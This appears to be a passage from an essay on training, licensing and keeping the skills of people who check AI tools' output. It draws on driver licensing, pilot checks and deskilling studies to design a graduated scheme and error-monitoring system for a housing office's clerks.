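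Unrelated changes can make a licensing scheme look more effective than it is. *Description of Various Factors Contributing to Traffic Accidents in Youth* cites a study of crashes before and after a 2007 graduated licensing law. Crashes fell by 37% among drivers aged 16 to 17 and by 25% among those aged 18 to 20, but also by 15% among those aged 25 to 29, whom the law did not target. If other changes also reduced the youngest group's crashes by 15%, the law reduced them by a further 26% or so (1 − 0.63/0.85), which is still a large effect.

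Ohio offers a test of training and limits together. Applicants under 18 there need 24 hours of classes, 8 hours of professional driving lessons, 50 hours of practice and at least six months with a learner's permit, and they face restrictions typical of graduated licensing. Applicants aged 18 or over are exempt from all of this. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, followed 123,294 new drivers for a year:

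| Age when licensed | Training and limits | Crashes per 1,000 drivers in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Yes | 129.7 |
| 17 | Yes | 158.3 |
| 18 | No | 179.9 |
| 19–20 | No | 156.2 |
| 21–24 | No | 130.5 |

The 16-year-olds crashed less than the 18-year-olds, the opposite of what one would normally expect. The gap was still 19% after the researchers adjusted for neighbourhood income and education, time with a permit and performance in the driving test. The package as a whole therefore probably helped, although people who get a licence at 16 may differ in other ways from those who wait.

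The study can't separate the effect of the training from that of the limits, because the same drivers had both. It also counted crashes per driver, not per mile, so a teenager who drives less at night could have fewer crashes without being more skilful. Drivers licensed at 21 to 24, who weren't subject to the training requirement or the limits, did as well as the 16-year-olds.

The comparison with driver education suggests that restrictions matter more than instruction. Lessons alone had little lasting effect on crashes, whereas Russell and colleagues found that schemes with more restrictions appeared to prevent more deaths. The researchers did not establish which restrictions help most. Supervised practice could also matter, since it combines instruction with a restriction on driving alone.

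Most AI users are adults, so it matters whether such schemes help only teenagers. The UK summary reports fewer collisions for new drivers of all ages. Some places already apply the rules to adults. *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2007 reform in Queensland, Australia, where such requirements typically apply to new drivers under 25. The reform required 100 hours of supervised driving and restricted using phones, carrying passengers at night and driving powerful cars.

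An office can't copy these limits directly. A teenager who isn't allowed to drive at night can stay at home and avoid the dangerous trip. If a new clerk isn't allowed to approve letters, the tenants still need them, so somebody else has to check them or write them by hand. The limit makes tenants safer only if that person makes fewer mistakes than the clerk would.

### Hazard-perception tests

Some driving exams include a hazard-perception test, which is much closer to catching AI errors than a quiz on road signs is. The test shows real traffic filmed from the driver's seat. *The effects of orally ingested Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol on drivers' hazard perception* describes a version in which people watch 30 clips and click on another road user as soon as they predict that the driver will have to brake or swerve. Their score is their average response time. People who take the test twice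 see different clips, so they can't improve by remembering the answers.

*Visual motion sensitivity and driving performance and safety* reports that people who respond more slowly on the hazard perception test have more crashes, both before and after taking it. Slower responses also went with more heavy braking on real roads. This is evidence that the test measures something relevant, but not that requiring it prevents crashes. *Hazard Perception and Prediction test for walking, riding a bike and driving* cites an estimate that adding the test to British licensing reduced some kinds of crash. That estimate can't come from a randomized trial, because all British learners have to take the test.

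Even ordinary driving test results partly predict later risk. In Ohio, each failed attempt before getting a licence was associated with 8% more crashes in the following year.

A test with planted errors is the natural equivalent for AI users, and it can also use real material and give each person different items. It most lacks evidence linking scores to later performance, which hazard-perception tests already have. To get that evidence, someone would need to test clerks, follow them for months and see whether those with low scores let more wrong letters through.

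### Safer cars and trained pilots

The largest reduction in the table came from electronic stability control, a change to the car that works even for drivers who have forgotten their lessons or never had any.

Congress took up this approach in 1966 with the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which had the federal government set safety standards for new vehicles. The Highway Safety Act of the same year covered driver education and licensing through state safety programmes, but most states had already required driving licences for decades. The new step was national regulation of the product, so the history of car safety supports setting standards for AI tools at least as much as it supports licensing their users.

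The housing office could make a similar change by having ordinary software check every deadline against the regulation before a clerk sees the letter. Going by the earlier figures for deadline lookups, this would remove nearly half of all serious errors, regardless of which clerk was on duty. Clerks might catch a smaller share of the remaining errors because of the prevalence effect, but few training courses could reduce errors as much.

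Driving licence rules have also lagged behind automation. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)127* (2023) found that driver-assistance systems require new skills and knowledge that the EU's licensing rules did not then cover. Drivers had to renew their licences every ten years, but only as an administrative step. Someone could therefore have passed the test before such systems were common without ever having to show that they could supervise one. This makes the ordinary driving licence a poor model for the most important part of an AI user's job, which is supervising automation.

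Pilots' licences are a closer model for licensing AI users. A US pilot needs a separate qualification, called a type rating, to command a jet or any aircraft with a maximum take-off weight above 12,500 pounds. In Europe, a type rating lasts one year, and the pilot has to pass a proficiency check to renew it. Examiners often use simulators, where they can safely make an engine fail and watch how the pilot responds, much as a tester might plant an error in an AI tool's output to see whether the user catches it. It is hard to know how many accidents the checks prevent, because every airline pilot has to take them and there is no unchecked group for comparison.

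Unlike the single licence proposed on LessWrong, a type rating for an AI tool would test people on the tool they use. But while an airliner's controls change little from year to year, an AI developer can replace a model overnight, so a yearly check would miss most updates. The office would do better to retest its clerks when its sample checks show that the tool is making new kinds of error.

Experience also affects drivers and AI users differently. New drivers are at the greatest risk in their first months, so it makes sense to relax the rules later. People who watch a reliable machine may become less careful with time, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did over a session. They may also never hear about their mistakes, such as approving a wrong letter, whereas drivers often get an immediate fright. A scheme that relaxed supervision after a fixed period could therefore do so just as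 users were becoming less careful.

### A graduated scheme for one office

The housing office could set up a graduated scheme without a new law. New clerks would check the tool's letters, and an experienced colleague would reread each one before it went out. Clerks could send routine letters alone once they had caught enough planted errors, however many weeks that took.

The cost rule gives a reasonable pass mark. With the error rate and loss from the first example, suppose that the clerk catches a share c of the serious errors and the colleague catches 60% of what is left. Rereading then prevents

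0.02 × (1 − c) × 0.6 × £500 = £6 × (1 − c)

of loss per letter. It costs about £2, as before, so it is worthwhile until c reaches about 67%. For a beginner who catches 40% of errors, rereading prevents £3.60 of loss per letter. For a clerk who catches 80%, it prevents only £1.20, and the colleague's time is better spent elsewhere. If the two tend to miss the same errors, rereading is worth less and the pass mark should be lower.

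For a letter that could lead to a tenant's eviction, the loss might be £5,000. Rereading then prevents an expected loss of £60 × (1 − c) and remains worthwhile until c reaches about 97%. Few clerks will ever show that they are this reliable, so a colleague should always reread these letters.

| Stage | What the clerk may do | What the office checks |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Check letters, with a colleague rereading all of them | Catch rate and false-alarm rate on planted errors and correct letters |
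| Intermediate | Send routine letters alone | The same rates, from planted letters mixed into daily work |
| Full | Also supervise an AI agent and reread learners' letters | The same rates, plus a test with the agent's action log |
| Every stage | Have a colleague reread letters where a mistake could cost thousands | How many errors the colleague finds |

At one planted letter a day, a clerk would see 80 in about four months. A catch rate of 67% measured on those 80 letters would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the office would sometimes promote the wrong person. Such mistakes do little harm when the clerk is near the pass mark, because rereading then saves about as much as it costs. The office should also hold back a clerk who reaches 67% only by rejecting many correct letters, since each of those costs £10 to redo.

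Clerks at every stage would keep receiving planted letters. If someone's catch rate fell clearly below the mark, the colleague would go back to rereading their letters. This should be routine and carry no penalty. Otherwise clerks would have a reason to hunt for planted letters instead of real errors.

To find out whether the scheme works, the office would need a comparison group. It could start a randomly chosen half of its clerks on the scheme and the others a few months later. The obvious measure is how many serious errors reach tenants, which is about 8 per 1,000 letters in the first example. A 21% reduction, the median for graduated licensing, would bring that down to about 6.3. To have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction, the office would need to check about 40,000 letters from each group thoroughly. A single office could hardly check that many, but many offices running the same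 trial might.

Planting errors in letters would give a faster result, but it would measure only the clerks' own checking. If the whole improvement came from that checking, their catch rate would have to rise from 60% to about 68%. Detecting that rise would take about 510 planted letters per group, which seven clerks in each group would receive in four months. The office would need more clerks if they differed widely in skill. It would also have to keep a separate record of errors that only the colleague caught.

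The trial should also count how many letters each group finishes and how long tenants wait for them. A tenant who has 14 days to appeal loses some of that time if the letter can't go out until a colleague rereads it.

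## Keeping the skill when the machine does most of the work

A clerk who passes every stage of a graduated scheme can still get worse afterwards. Once the tool writes the letters, the clerk seldom has to work out a deadline, and as Bainbridge warned, skills fade without use. A beginner who joins later may never have worked one out. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses the term "deskilling" for the loss of a skill someone once had. It notes that deskilling is relatively easy to see, because the person used to do better on the same assessments. A beginner has no earlier score, so an office can put the missing skill down to ordinary inexperience.

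### Experienced people who fall out of practice

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark a suspected growth on the screen. Doctors usually measure quality by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 19 doctors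 had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so anything else that changed that winter could also have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 in the three months before AI to 1,382 in the three months after. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could explain the result. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, so they could not check whether the doctors were hurrying.

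The examinations with AI also give a reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% of examinations before the software arrived. That difference could be due to chance, but if AI had harmed only unaided work, doctors using it should have found adenomas at least as often as before. Different patients or busier days would explain a fall in both aided and unaided examinations.

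Another, weaker objection, from *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), is that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in the number of adenomas per colonoscopy. But that number fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, and the fall narrowly missed statistical significance.

Later studies of colonoscopy have not found the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after it. The margin of error allows a fall of about five percentage points, so the trial makes a large lasting loss unlikely but can't exclude a modest one.

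Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because their own study tested doctors after the AI was removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If so, deskilling might be temporary. However, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a centre that had AI in half its examination rooms for three years, and detection without AI didn't decline there either, though the doctors' three more years of experience could have hidden a small loss.

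Airline pilots have long worked with automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these thinking tasks.

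Manual skills can fade too. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who get less practice, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience. Thinking skills matter more for an overseer, because recognising a failed instrument is close to what the housing clerk does when a date in a draft looks wrong.

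### Beginners who never acquire it

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects people learning something new. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. (Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% and 67%.) The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code and smallest on questions about reading it. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

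The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
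| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on it to find and fix faults | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged 33%. But people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn from the start. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show how much either group would remember a month later.

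Experiments on simpler tasks support the same conclusion. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people worked on arithmetic or reading problems. After 10 to 15 minutes, those who lost access to AI did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. The effect on persistence matters for oversight because a clerk who can't find a rule right away has to keep looking.

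*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils, which estimated that their homework marks were higher but their exam marks lower after they began using AI. It also cites a 2024 study in which people did better with AI and showed no loss of skill afterwards. In a third study, people who checked claims with AI help became less accurate over several weeks at judging new claims alone just after using it. That study had no comparison group working without AI.

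Results for trainee doctors and dentists are more favourable. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI and three who learned without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations after training, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% and the others in 30.3%. Although the study covered 6,000 patients, each group had only three doctors, so one unusually careful doctor could account for much of the difference.

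*Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* (Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 79 students had an hour of training in judging tooth decay on X-rays, with or without AI markings. When tested without AI a day later, the two groups showed no difference in skill, scoring 27.7 and 27.4 out of 60. Neither group had improved on its score from before the training, so the lesson may have taught too little for AI to help or harm.

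*Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* pooled 12 randomised trials of medical simulation training. AI-assisted training worked better than traditional training for surgical and other invasive procedures, but made no clear difference for assessment and diagnosis, which are closer to checking an AI tool's output.

These results need not conflict with the programming trial. The colonoscopy software marked a spot on the screen, but the trainee still had to steer the camera and decide what the spot was, whereas the chat assistant in the programming trial could do the whole job. *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* suggests that teachers matter too, although the group that did best also got extra time with them, and the test was multiple choice. Even for colonoscopy, the effect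 on later unaided work is an open question, and *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five randomised trials, calls it the priority for research.

### Which skills checking still needs

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more. Accountants stopped adding columns by hand when software took over, and moved to work that needed more judgement. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* predicts that AI will similarly augment doctors and take over repetitive work such as billing and scheduling. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that pooled evidence from earlier technologies mostly contradicts the fear of deskilling.

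This argument holds for skills that aren't needed to catch the tool's mistakes. If the housing clerk forgot how to lay out a letter, tenants would be no worse off. Shen and Tamkin expect that programmers will have less need to remember exact commands, but will still need to find faults and understand concepts to supervise AI-written code.

The office can work out which skills to keep by taking errors its tool has made and asking what a person had to know to notice each one. A clerk can use a calculator to multiply 9 by £150 exactly, but needs enough feel for numbers to see that a bill of £14,500 is far too high. To notice a missing exception, the clerk has to know the rules well enough to suspect that one exists.

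People often learn a skill they still need by doing a task that has become unnecessary. Clerks, for example, came to know the tenancy rules by writing letters by hand, even though that may now be an obsolete way to produce letters. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* raises the concern that ultrasound trainees who learn to measure only with AI may never be able to recognise a wrong measurement, though it acknowledges that nobody has shown this directly in ultrasound. An office that drops an old task should therefore check what else its staff were learning from it.

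### What each remedy costs

The most obvious remedy is regular work without AI. Suppose clerks write one letter in 20 by hand, which takes 20 minutes instead of the six needed to check a draft. At £18 an hour, each handwritten letter costs an extra £4.20, or 21p when spread over 20 letters. In the first housing example, one percentage point of catch rate is worth 0.02 × 0.01 × £500 = 10p per letter. The practice therefore pays for itself if it prevents the catch rate from falling by just over two percentage points.

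Nobody has shown that doing one letter in 20 without AI would maintain the skill. The findings on pilots' recent practice support the idea, but the Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI. If their decline was a real loss of skill, even that much unaided work didn't prevent it, and one letter in 20 may be far too little.

The office would also have to switch the tool off for those letters. In an early pilot of the programming trial, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot, with a stricter warning, about 25% still did.

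An easier way to keep the skill is to attempt a task before asking the tool. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for AI help more when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. This evidence is only suggestive, because weaker solvers may have asked more often. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* cites a school experiment in which practising maths with GPT-4 harmed pupils' later unaided work, but a version designed as a tutor did less harm.

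Clerks should look up each deadline anyway, and doing so before opening the draft takes no longer. Attempting a whole letter first would cost as much as writing it by hand, so the office might reserve that for beginners. If a new clerk wrote the first 50 letters alone, the extra cost would be £210. If this raised the clerk's catch rate by five points, worth 50p a letter, the office would recover that cost after 420 letters.

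Rotation means moving people between jobs so that some of their work exercises the skill. A clerk could spend one month a year on the appeals desk, where tenants challenge wrong decisions and the clerk has to find the rule that settles each case. This would also show clerks which errors they had missed. Work would be slower after each move, and colleagues would have to spend time explaining the job. There seems to be no trial of rotation among AI users. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy centres where doctors alternated between working with and without AI, and the centres' results conflict.

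Periodic retesting, which airlines already require of pilots, mainly detects a decline in skill. A 100-letter test takes ten hours, or £180 of a clerk's time. If the clerk gets feedback on each mistake, the test also provides some practice. The office should run the first test before the tool arrives, to have a baseline for later scores.

### How to notice a decline early

An office that counts only the errors reaching tenants could miss a decline in its staff's skill, because a good tool can reduce those errors even as its users get worse. At US veterans' hospitals that received colonoscopy AI, adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9%, while detection fell slightly at hospitals without the AI, according to *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026). An editorial published with that study warned that AI could be a crutch that hides trainees' weaknesses until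 it is taken away.

Planted errors in daily work can reveal a decline sooner than a yearly test if someone keeps a running score. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, and the three-year colonoscopy study used a form of it to track detection rates. In a simple version for the housing office, each clerk's score starts at zero. It rises by one when the clerk misses a planted error and falls by one when the clerk catches one, but never goes below zero. If the score reaches eight, a manager looks into it.

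For a clerk who normally catches 60% of errors, the score keeps drifting back to zero. If the catch rate falls below 50%, the score tends to climb. With one planted letter each working day, or about 20 a month, the average waits are:

| Clerk's true catch rate | Planted letters until the score reaches eight | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (no decline) | 329 | 16 months |
| 50% | 72 | Three and a half months |
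| 40% | 30 | Six weeks |

A clerk who hasn't declined will therefore set off a false alarm about once every 16 months. Raising the limit above eight would make false alarms rarer but delay real ones. An office whose clerks normally catch 80% would need different points, since their score would hardly move until they were much worse.

An alarm doesn't show why the clerk is missing errors. To find out, the manager could give the clerk a short test in a quiet room, with errors in a fifth of the letters. If the clerk does as well as on an earlier test of the same kind, the clerk still has the knowledge, and attention is the likelier problem. Shorter checking sessions and feedback may then help more than a course. If the clerk does worse, the clerk probably needs practice without the tool.

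Checking for a decline in scores won't identify beginners who never learned the skill. If the office kept earlier clerks' results, it can compare beginners with what those clerks scored after the same number of months.
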